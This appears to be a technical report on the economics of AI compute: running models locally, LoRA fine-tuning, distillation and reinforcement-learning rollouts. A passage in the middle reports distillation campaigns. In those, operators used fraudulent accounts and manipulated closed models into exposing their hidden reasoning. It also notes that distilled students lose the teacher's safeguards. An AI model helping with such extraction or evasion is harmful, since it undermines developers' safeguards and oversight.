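At the smallest scale, an operator can be one person with a laptop. The program llama.cpp can run on an ordinary processor and store weights in as few as 4 bits each. At exactly 4 bits, the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters take up 3.5 GB, which fits in a normal computer's memory, while Ergo's take up 550 GB. Local inference therefore lets far more people run models than rented servers do, but mostly much smaller models.

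*Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* examines 7,681 accepted changes to llama.cpp's code between March 2023 and March 2026. By the end of that period the program supported 17 kinds of hardware interface, including ones from Apple, Intel and Qualcomm, which sell few or no chips for cloud AI. Nvidia's CUDA nevertheless accounts for about 800 of the changes, nearly twice as many as Apple's Metal. It also accounts for 24.3 per cent of downloads from the project's release page, compared with 8.7 per cent for Apple, 6.3 per cent for Huawei and 5.5 per cent for AMD. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since many people run llama.cpp inside other programs such as Ollama and LM Studio.

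The study is mainly concerned with who controls the program. Individual volunteers made about 65 per cent of the accepted changes in the earliest quarters and about 30 per cent by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. In February 2026, the founders joined Hugging Face, which distributes most of the models people run with the program. Anyone can still copy and run the code without permission, but support for a new model or chip increasingly depends on people whose employers have their own commercial reasons to provide it.

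### The models that nobody else can host

All of this applies only to models whose developers publish the weights. An operator cannot download GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Opus 5.5, however many chips it has. In Amazon's own software-engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4, ahead of OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro but behind GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed ones by about four months.

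For many tasks, a lag of four months hardly matters. A model that sorts insurance claims well in August still does so in December. The lag matters more where the newest model can do something no earlier one could, or where competitors gain from having it first. An operator also has to change models every few months to stay only four months behind, and each change requires new tests and sometimes new software.

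The lag can stay short only while someone keeps paying to train strong models and giving them away. Amazon can recover the cost when customers run Ergo on its cloud, and it can easily afford the expense because its profits are large. A developer that earns most of its income by selling access to its best model would be giving away its product by releasing that model.

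## Fine-tuning and distillation: which steps need training hardware

An operator that has downloaded an open-weight model can change it as well as run it. Changing the weights usually involves training, which chips built only for decode cannot do. But fine-tuning often takes less than a thousandth of the computation used to pretrain the same model, so the operator needs only a few suitable chips rather than a large cluster.

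### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning continues training every weight in the model on new examples. Each step works as it does in pretraining and takes the same 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a dense model with 32 billion parameters needs 512 GB, plus memory for activations.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves the original weights frozen. It adds two thin matrices, B and A, beside a weight matrix W, and the model then uses (apart from a constant scaling factor)

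W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, it contains 26.2 million weights. At a rank of 16, B has 5,120 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they contain 163,840 weights, less than 1 per cent of the number in W. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is initially unchanged, and training changes only A and B.

In a model with the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, rank-16 adapters on all the large matrices in every layer total about 134 million parameters, or 0.4 per cent of the model. The chip has to store gradients and optimizer averages only for the adapter parameters.

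| 32-billion-parameter model | Frozen weights | Everything being trained | Total before activations | Trainium3 chips to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | none | 512 GB | 512 GB | 4 |
| LoRA, 16-bit base | 64 GB | 2 GB | 66 GB | 1 |
| LoRA, 4-bit base | 16 GB | 2 GB | 18 GB | 1 |

With a 4-bit base model and short training texts, the fine-tuning job fits on a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. For a model as large as Ergo, using LoRA with a 16-bit base model cuts the memory needed from 17.6 TB to a little over 2.2 TB, or from 123 Trainium3 chips to about 16.

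LoRA saves much less arithmetic than memory. It skips only the gradient calculation for the frozen weights, which reduces the total from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 4.

The small adapters also limit how much the model can learn. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the dataset held more information than the adapters could store. A hospital that wants its letters written in a certain format is well within this limit, but a developer that wants to teach a model a new language may exceed it.

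### Which rival chips can compute gradients

Any accelerator could do the arithmetic needed to compute a gradient. The differences lie in memory and software.

| Chip | Can run a teacher model | Can train a student model |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's GPUs | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's TPU | Yes | Yes |
| Cerebras's wafer | Yes | Yes, with the weights in a separate memory unit |
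| Groq 3 LPU | Yes, paired with GPUs | No |
| The SRAM chips in Trainium3SR | Yes, paired with Trainium3 | No |

LoRA almost removes the memory barrier for the LPU. The 66 GB in the table would fill about 130 LPUs, roughly half a rack, though activations from long texts would also need space. But renting one GPU for a day is much easier, because using LPUs would require the operator to write its own software for the backward pass, on a chip that Nvidia sells for decode.

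AMD's GPUs and Trainium are better suited to fine-tuning than to pretraining because most of the difficulties described earlier are smaller. The model's design is already fixed, so engineers need to write each backward kernel only once. Hardware rarely fails during a job on eight chips, and if a faulty kernel spoils the result, the operator loses a few days rather than a few months. Amazon, for example, moved Ergo to Trainium only after pretraining.

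### Fine-tuning as a service

A company without suitable chips can pay someone else to run the training. Thinking Machines launched Tinker, a service for this, in October 2025. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), Tinker assigns the GPUs, schedules the work and saves the model's state during training, while the customer controls the process with short Python commands. Sacra's *Thinking Machines* describes separate commands for running the forward and backward passes, updating the weights and generating text. Customers pay per million tokens. Tinker has offered models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters.

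Tinker uses LoRA, which lets several customers' training runs share the same hardware, according to The Decoder. The runs can share one frozen copy of the base model, with each customer adding only an adapter. The finished models can share a base copy in the same way. An adapter for the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 0.27 GB at 16 bits, so a host could store the base model and a hundred customers' adapters in 91 GB, compared with 6.4 TB for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies.

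Tinker's customers can download the models they fine-tune and run them elsewhere, so they can become operators as well as users. OpenAI has also sold fine-tuning, but of closed models that stay on its servers, so its customers remain users. Tinker's customers still have to start from a model it offers. The catalogue site LLM Reference listed only three in November 2026, though its list may be incomplete.

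Services like Tinker support proposition 3, but they depend little on rival chips. InfoQ describes Tinker's hardware only as GPUs, and the savings come from LoRA and from sharing hardware.

### The teacher's half and the student's half

Distillation combines two steps with different hardware needs. First, the teacher model generates answers to a large set of questions, which is ordinary inference. The developer then fine-tunes the student model on those answers, which requires a chip that can compute gradients. The two steps can happen months apart, in different countries and on different makes of chip, because only a text file passes between them.

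Suppose a company collects 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens, or 4 billion tokens in all, and trains a 32-billion-parameter student on them twice. By the usual formula, training takes

6 × 32 billion × 8 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Nvidia's GB300 performs about 2.5 petaFLOPS on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent of that speed, the run takes about 430 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on eight GPUs. It costs about $2,000 at the hypothetical rent of $4.62 per GPU-hour used earlier.

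The teacher's answers usually cost more. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal et al., 2026) gives prices for DeepSeek-R1 at its launch and for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the price of Claude Fable, a more capable Anthropic model.

| Teacher | Price per million output tokens | Cost of 4 billion tokens | Teacher's share of total cost |
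|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | $2.19 | $8,760 | 81% |
| Ergo on Bedrock | $3 | $12,000 | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $25 | $100,000 | 98% |
| Claude Fable | $50 | $200,000 | 99% |

Cheaper inference reduces only the cost of generating the teacher's answers. If Amazon halved Ergo's price, the project's total cost would fall from $14,000 to $8,000, whereas halving the cost of training would save only $1,000. With a closed teacher, nearly all the money goes on answers, but the developer sets the price and may keep any hardware savings.

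Inference may no longer be the main expense for a company that hosts an open-weight teacher. In the earlier GB300 illustration, a fully used GPU that served each user slowly produced a million tokens for $0.11, at a very large owner's costs. At that rate, four billion tokens would cost $440, while training the student would cost about $990 on the same basis. A larger teacher would cost more to run.

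Distillation also doesn't need the speed of SRAM chips, because nobody is waiting for the answers. The operator can run the teacher in the largest batches that fit, where GPUs and Trainium are cheapest. Cheap tokens do make it affordable to discard bad answers. A developer that generates four answers to each question and keeps the best needs 16 billion tokens from the teacher, but training the student costs the same as before.

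For an ordinary company, these sums are all small next to wages. An engineer on $200,000 a year costs nearly $17,000 a month, more than the project with Ergo as the teacher. Rival chips can make distillation cheaper, but the cost of computing was not the reason most companies had not tried it.

### What students have gained

DeepSeek provided the best-known early example in January 2025. It fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, roughly three-quarters of them worked reasoning, and did not use reinforcement learning on the students. Its results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions mentioned earlier, included these:

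| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5 | 49.1 |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The student models all trained on the same samples, so the large differences between them come from their base models. DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model, without a teacher's answers, and the resulting model scored only 47 per cent on AIME. Training the smaller model on a stronger model's answers worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

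Four months later, DeepSeek distilled an updated R1 into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base. The distilled model scored 86 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, ten points above Alibaba's own model of that size. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, it scored 61.1 per cent, slightly below Alibaba's 62 and well below the updated R1's 81. Distillation did not improve the science score, probably because GPQA questions depend more on stored knowledge and an 8-billion-parameter model can hold only a limited amount.

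Very small datasets can work too. *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50 per cent, and to 56.7 per cent when it was also made to think for longer. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they must mainly have taught the model to use what it had already learned in pretraining.

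A stronger teacher model does not always produce a better student. *OpenThoughts* (Guha et al., 2025) found that QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, produced better students than DeepSeek's R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the tests the students were being trained for. After training on 1.2 million examples, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 53 per cent on AIME 2025, 15 points more than DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. A developer that cannot use a closed model as a teacher may therefore lose less than the gap in test scores between closed and open models suggests.

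Alibaba obtained one of the most efficient results of 2025 with a different method, on-policy distillation. The student model generates the answers and the teacher model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token, so the student learns from its own mistakes. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation reached 74.4 per cent on AIME 2024 after 1,800 GPU-hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6 per cent after 17,920. The method needs the teacher's token probabilities, which an operator can get from any open-weight model it runs but which sellers of closed models seldom provide in full.

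By 2026, companies outside the AI industry were distilling narrower skills. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes a February paper by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, then trained a smaller model to do the planning. Reuters found similar work throughout a collection of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents. In January, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package that supports distillation for use in factories.

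Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation greatly improved the student model's coding, reasoning and use of software tools. The student also became more capable in areas such as biology and cyber operations, even when the teacher's answers contained little about them. It did not acquire the safeguards that restrict what Claude will help with. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter limits on distillation, but the finding fits the *s1* result, since better reasoning helps with many subjects.

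### Access to the teacher

An operator can query its own copy of an open-weight model as often as it likes, subject to the licence. Closed models come with more restrictions. OpenAI's terms prohibit customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic requires permission to do so. These terms are probably aimed at a start-up that plans to sell a general assistant rather than a clinic that wants a small model to sort its letters.

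The terms are contracts, and other legal protection is uncertain. LawAI, a research institute, points out that a trade secret must be secret, whereas anyone with an account can obtain ordinary output. It is easier to accuse a company of theft if it uses thousands of false accounts to collect far more output than a normal customer could, but a normal customer might still have received each answer. The institute thinks the case would be different if the company had obtained complete hidden reasoning.

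Hidden reasoning is the text a model generates to work through a problem before its final answer. R1 displayed this text in full, and it was the most valuable part of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples. Developers of closed models usually show only a summary, or nothing, although customers pay for the hidden tokens. A student model trained only on final answers therefore has no examples of the steps that led to them.

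Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported attempts to get around this protection. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing their reasoning in visible form. Anthropic found that some attempts on Claude had also succeeded. According to International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, Anthropic later told reporters that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Unnamed sources cited in the article said that Chinese developers responded by turning to OpenAI's models.

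### The accusations of 2026

American companies made their main accusations in February and September. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its response. The September report covered campaigns by seven developers based in China. The Decoder reported Google's complaint about a campaign against Gemini, and The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives OpenAI's figures.

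| Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February | Not named | More than 100,000 requests |
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | More than 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | More than 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | More than 151 million exchanges, May to July |
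| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | More than 12 million exchanges in 14 days in July |
| OpenAI, September | In part, people associated with Moonshot AI | 16,000 requests in two days, within a cluster of more than 15,000 users |

These numbers are hard to compare with the size of a training set. Alibaba's alleged total is almost 190 times the number of samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models, but an AI agent may need a hundred exchanges to complete one programming task. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its training software, and that Moonshot sent some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. If each of the 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 output tokens, those tokens would have cost $3.8 million at the list price of Opus 4.6, a small sum for a company of Alibaba's size to spend on training data.

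American officials took up the accusations. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that he also alleged Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 systems in Thailand, probably to train its models. In September, the FBI and other agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory.

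Moonshot replied that K3's performance came from original changes to the model's architecture. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, found some researchers who said the distillation claims lacked evidence and others who praised K3's technical innovations. China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless. It described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use and accused Washington of a double standard, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Fortune (2026) raised a related point in February by mentioning Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it had agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement.

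The two sides are partly answering different questions. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the lack of permission. It bases its attributions on account records, IP addresses and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check those records, but Anthropic's claims are detailed enough that it is hard to believe nothing happened. In February, for example, Anthropic said MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

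How much the student models gained from distillation is less certain than whether their developers collected the data. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Similar answers from two models don't show how much one gained from the other, and nobody outside the companies can retrain K3 without the disputed data to see how much worse it would be.

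The most recent claim came in October, when The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's output. No public technical evidence confirms this. Even if it is true, K3.1 Pro did not catch up with Astra in Amazon's software-engineering test, where Astra beat Ergo and Ergo beat K3.1 Pro.

### Dependence on a pretrained base

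Distillation takes little compute because another company has already done most of the student's training. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5-32B on up to 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tuning run in the worked example would use about 1/2,250 as much. Replacing those 18 trillion tokens with a teacher's output would cost $54 million at Ergo's price, not including the cost of training on them.

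The company in the example therefore relies on two expensive models, the teacher and the base. Both can come from open-weight developers, but if those developers stopped releasing new models, the students would gradually fall behind. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who trained a Qwen model on answers from OpenAI's o1, similarly warned in 2024 that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by whoever builds the more advanced models.

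Some of this dependence may be indirect. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Qwen models are a popular base for fine-tuning, so if Anthropic is right, a small company that has never had an Anthropic account may be building on skills copied from Claude. Capability spreads widely this way, but it still starts with a few developers that can afford to pretrain the strongest models.

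Distillation also gets around only part of a chip shortage. When a Chinese developer buys answers from Claude, the teacher model runs on American companies' hardware, but the developer must still train the student, starting from a base model that it has pretrained itself or taken from someone else. Anthropic argues for export controls on chips because distillation at scale also requires advanced chips. That argument is much stronger for a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, than for a 32-billion-parameter student that eight GPUs can train in two days.

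### A forecast of two markets

Belova and colleagues expect the market to divide into "commodity intelligence" and "premium reasoning". The first would come from distilled models that run cheaply on phones, laptops and older hardware, where the user pays mainly for electricity. The second would come from expensive models in a few large data centres, and companies would reserve it for their most valuable work.

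By their figures, a small model needs little time or power. A laptop processor running a model with 8 billion parameters answers a 64-token prompt in about 0.4 seconds and draws about 7 watts. They also expect cheaper inference to increase total use, so demand for large data centres could grow even as more work moves to people's own devices.

The evidence on prices is less convincing. Belova and colleagues compare the price of Opus 4.6, $25 per million output tokens, with that of R1 at its launch, $2.19, an 11.4-fold difference. But R1 is the teacher of the distilled models and needs a server, so the comparison is between two large models in data centres.

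Ergo falls between the two categories. It is far too large for a laptop, but anyone can download it, and at $3 per million output tokens it costs about an eighth as much as Opus 4.6. Much of the competition among the hosts described earlier takes place in this middle range. Smaller distilled models could take over simpler work, but the results of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen student, which excelled at competition mathematics and did not improve in science, suggest that they will do so one skill at a time.

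Belova and colleagues would not rely on distillation because, they warn, training a model on another model's text often makes it deteriorate or soon reach a performance ceiling. They would instead train small specialist models on examples generated from structured knowledge, such as databases of medical facts or formal mathematical proofs, whose correctness a program can check. That would reduce the need for a teacher model, but the specialists would still start from pretrained small models.

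## Reinforcement learning uses inference chips inside training

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own answers, and because every update changes the model, it has to keep generating new ones. A run alternates between generating and training hundreds of times or more, whereas in ordinary distillation the teacher can finish all its answers before the student starts training. A chip that cannot train a model can still generate the answers for reinforcement learning.

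### One step, from rollouts to new weights

The start-up Prime Intellect published the settings it used to train INTELLECT-3, an open-weight model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. The paper, *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025), describes a run on 60 servers, each with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs.

Each step began with 256 problems. The generating servers produced 16 rollouts per problem, 4,096 in total, each up to 65,536 tokens long.

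Programs then scored the rollouts. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and a small language model rechecked any answer marked wrong, because fixed rules reject some correct answers. In programming, the code had to pass up to 15 tests. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls the scoring time negligible. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which covers two models trained to reason in Cantonese, reports a total scoring time of about 11 seconds for 150 steps. Software-engineering tasks take longer, since INTELLECT-3 could act up to 200 times in a code repository before the tests ran. Most of that extra work runs on ordinary processors.

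The training servers subtracted the average score for each problem from the score of each rollout. If 4 of 16 rollouts were correct and a correct answer earned one point, the average would be 0.25, so the correct rollouts would count as +0.75 and the others as −0.25. Training makes the tokens in rollouts with positive values more likely and those in the others less likely. When all 16 rollouts succeed or all fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing, so Prime Intellect discarded those rollouts.

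Apart from this weighting, the update works like a step of pretraining. The training servers then sent the new weights to the generating servers.

### How much of the time goes on generation

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which generating rollouts took roughly 70, 85 and over 90 per cent of the time per training step, with the highest figure for long outputs. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that it took 58–71 per cent for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

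The share of reinforcement learning time spent generating answers depends heavily on their length. In the first stage of CantoneseLLM's reinforcement learning, generation took 37 per cent of the time for the 8-billion-parameter model and 23 per cent for the 30-billion-parameter one. In the second stage, when answers were longer, the shares rose to 81 and 87 per cent.

Generation takes this long even though it needs less arithmetic than training. By the usual formulas, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6. For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect used 44 servers to generate and 16 to train. If it had trained on every rollout, generation would have taken about eight times as many GPU-hours per FLOP as training, but the true ratio is lower because it discarded some rollouts. *SortedRL* (2026) attributes slow generation to limited HBM bandwidth, which is also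 the bottleneck in decode for ordinary users.

A few long answers can also delay a whole step. *EfficientRollout* reports that in one step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 99 per cent of the rollouts finished within 30 seconds but the last took 123. For three-quarters of that time, the GPUs were working on at most 1 per cent of the rollouts. SRAM chips such as the Groq LPU are fastest when handling only a few conversations at once, so a developer could in principle use them to finish the last rollouts.

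Faster generation shortens only part of a reinforcement learning step. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports that, in one test, speculative decoding cut generation from 100 to 57 seconds per step, but the whole step ran only 1.41 times as fast because training took as long as before. Similarly, if generation accounts for 70 per cent of a run's cost, a chip that halves the price of each generated token reduces the total by 35 per cent.

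### Why the generating chips can be different or far away

Servers that generate rollouts, like those that answer users, don't need to exchange data with each other. Senghaas and colleagues found that once each server ran independently, total output rose in proportion to the number of servers.

The generating and training servers exchange little data relative to the time a step takes. INTELLECT-3's weights take up 212 GB at 16 bits per parameter and can be sent over one of the cluster's 400-gigabit links in about four seconds. An ordinary connection of one gigabit per second would need 28 minutes, slightly longer than the 25 minutes a step took. The data sent back for training is smaller, since 4,096 rollouts contain at most 268 million tokens, or about 1 GB. Generating servers in another city could therefore nearly keep up even at one gigabit per second, provided they could use weights a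 step or two old.

It is also practical to generate outputs on a different make of chip from the one used for training. INTELLECT-3's generating servers ran vLLM, a free program for serving models, with an added command for loading new weights. vLLM also runs on AMD's GPUs and on Trainium. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights but not its design, so the kernels engineers wrote to serve the model still work.

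### Outdated weights

In the simplest version of the cycle, the generating chips wait for the new weights. Every rollout then comes from the current model, but expensive hardware sits idle during each update. Most large systems avoid this idle time by letting the chips keep generating with older weights until the update finishes.

Old rollouts are less useful because they contain the successes and mistakes of an earlier model. Training too heavily on them can push the current model in the wrong direction. Prime Intellect briefly paused generation to load new weights and then continued the same answers, so a single rollout could contain text from several versions of the model. It discarded rollouts with text from more than eight versions. Without these mid-answer updates, each training step took more than twice as long.

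### Different probabilities from the same weights

Even with identical weights, the generating and training systems calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The generating system processes tokens one at a time, while the training system processes a whole answer together, which causes the same kind of rounding differences as changing chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference can make the router choose another expert, which changes the probabilities much more.

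Small differences between the token probabilities computed by the training and generating systems multiply over a long answer. If the training system's probability for every token were just 0.05 per cent higher, its probability for a 10,000-token answer would be about 150 times as high. The update depends on these probabilities, so such errors distort what the model learns.

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage this mismatch does. They chose 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, so a reliable training method should bring it close to 100 per cent on them. They first used the common number format BF16. A standard method reached 73 per cent in one software package and 84 per cent in another before performance collapsed. Correcting for the mismatch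 over whole answers kept training stable, but the model learned slowly and stopped at 95 per cent.

Switching both systems to FP16, an older format, brought the score to 99 per cent. Both formats use 16 bits, but BF16 covers a wider range of values and FP16 is more precise. The next number above 1 is about 1.008 in BF16 and 1.001 in FP16. Over whole answers, the mismatch was about 24 times smaller with FP16. Training in BF16 but generating answers in 32-bit numbers also prevented the collapse, though it made generation nearly three times slower.

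FP16 may not solve the problem for every combination of chips. Qi and colleagues warn that its narrow range could cause difficulties in extremely large models, and that developers seeking efficiency may move to 8-bit formats. They ran their main test only on Nvidia GPUs, so it does not measure the extra mismatch between chips from different makers. Trainium3's cost advantage in SemiAnalysis' coding benchmark was measured with a 4-bit model. Rollouts at 4 bits would differ more from a 16-bit training system, so a developer might have to give up part of that saving.

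Prime Intellect tolerated the mismatch and limited its effect. For each token, its software calculated

r = probability in the training system / probability in the generating system

and ignored the token if r was below 0.5 or above 5. It discarded the whole rollout if r fell below 0.00001 for any token. This also filters out much of the damage from old weights, because the training system uses the newest version. Senghaas and colleagues write that without such filtering, runs could crash after several days, even though they generated and trained on the same type of GPU.

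### Rollouts on Trainium

Chen and Patel wrote on 23 October 2026 that Anthropic runs both rollouts and customer inference on Trainium2 and Trainium3. They say this in their introduction and name no source.

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. James Bradbury, its head of compute, describes the same two uses on an AWS page about Trainium's customers, and Amazon also lists training and inference among the chips' workloads. "Training" could mean rollouts, fine-tuning, pretraining or a mixture, so these broader statements are compatible with Chen and Patel's but do not show which kinds of training the chips are used for.

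Albergotti (2025) reports in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of the chips, which are housed in Project Rainier's data centres in three states, did inference. Anthropic used some of them for training runs in the evening and paused those runs during the day, when customers needed more capacity. Rollouts would suit this schedule because the servers generating them can join or leave without stopping the others. Fine-tuning would also suit it, since a developer can save a run in the morning and resume it at night.

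The hardware makes the claim plausible. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis argued that Trainium2's high memory bandwidth per dollar suited Anthropic's plans for reinforcement learning. But Chen and Patel also write for SemiAnalysis, so its argument doesn't independently confirm the claim.

If they are right, some of Trainium's apparent inference business is part of training. That would be consistent with proposition 1, which says that rival chips gain business mainly in inference, because generating rollouts is inference. But we could infer much less from the proposition about who uses the chips to improve models and who uses them to serve customers.

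### Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

Developers seldom publish how they divide their computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported that the later training of R1, including that of a preliminary model, took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5 per cent of the 2.8 million it had used to train V3. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported that post-training cost more than 10 per cent as much as pretraining. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had used reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining.

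These figures suggest that reinforcement learning is growing, but they range from a twentieth of the computing used for pretraining to about the same amount. The companies they come from may count the work differently, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could each be at either end of the range. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less pretraining, which shows that the later stages of training had become more valuable but doesn't show how much computing they used.

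The comparison also depends heavily on the unit. Z.ai pretrained INTELLECT-3's base model, GLM-4.5-Air, on roughly 22 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. H200s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about 1.1 million GPU-hours to do this. Prime Intellect had 512 H200s for two months, or about 740,000 GPU-hours, which it spent on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and trial runs. Its work on the model therefore took about two-thirds as much chip time as the pretraining would need on H200s.

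Prime Intellect's reinforcement learning run used far fewer FLOP than the base model's pretraining. Each rollout token takes 8 FLOP per active parameter, 2 for generation and 6 for training, so matching pretraining would take about 16.5 trillion rollout tokens. At no more than 268 million tokens every 25 minutes, the run would have needed nearly three years. Attention calculations for long answers add FLOP to each token, which would shorten this considerably, but not to two months.

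Reinforcement learning may also encourage developers to do more pretraining. Rollouts take less compute on a smaller model, and a developer can make up for the smaller size by pretraining the model on more text. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a lecture by the chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, raises the possibility that models are 100 times over-trained for this reason, meaning that they are trained on far more text than would be best for a given pretraining budget. This is an outsider's estimate, but the reasoning suggests that a large reinforcement learning run need not replace a large pretraining run.

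### Extra training capacity for the largest developers

A developer with many customers needs enough inference chips for the busiest hours. At quieter times, it can use the spare chips to generate rollouts. If a quarter of Anthropic's one million Trainium2 chips were free for eight hours a night, they would provide two million chip-hours each night, more than twice what Prime Intellect used in two months, although an H200 is faster than a Trainium2. A newcomer without customers would have to rent all its capacity just for training.

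Orders for inference chips can therefore strengthen the developers that already do frontier pretraining. OpenAI could use Cerebras's wafers to generate rollouts as well as to answer users, leaving more of its GPUs free to compute gradients. The wafers don't have to be near those GPUs, which helps a developer that cannot get enough electricity at one site.

Reinforcement learning's use of inference chips weakens the original claim's contrast between inference chips that spread AI and pretraining clusters that concentrate it. A developer can buy the same Trainium chip to serve customers and to improve its next model.

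### What smaller groups have trained

Because rollouts need so little communication, a small group can also generate them on strangers' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes an earlier run in which Prime Intellect calculated the updates on its own trusted servers while untrusted computers elsewhere generated the rollouts. The rollouts could use weights that were two steps old, so training did not have to wait for data to be sent back and forth. This is much easier than decentralised pretraining, in which the scattered computers would also have to compute gradients.

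An untrusted contributor might submit text from a smaller model. The central servers can check a rollout by processing all its tokens at once, as in prefill, which takes far less time than generating it. However, an honest contributor's probabilities won't exactly match the servers' because of numerical differences between chips, so the check has to allow some error.

INTELLECT-2 mainly demonstrated its training method. It started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and gained only a point or two on most tests of mathematics and programming.

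INTELLECT-3 had a single cluster and better results. Prime Intellect first fine-tuned the base model on public datasets, many of which contained reasoning from DeepSeek's R1, and then used reinforcement learning. Its own tests included LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark:

| Score (%) | Parameters (billions) | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 81.9 |
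| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 82.0 | 61.5 | 73.3 | 73.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 355 | 90.3 | 73.0 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
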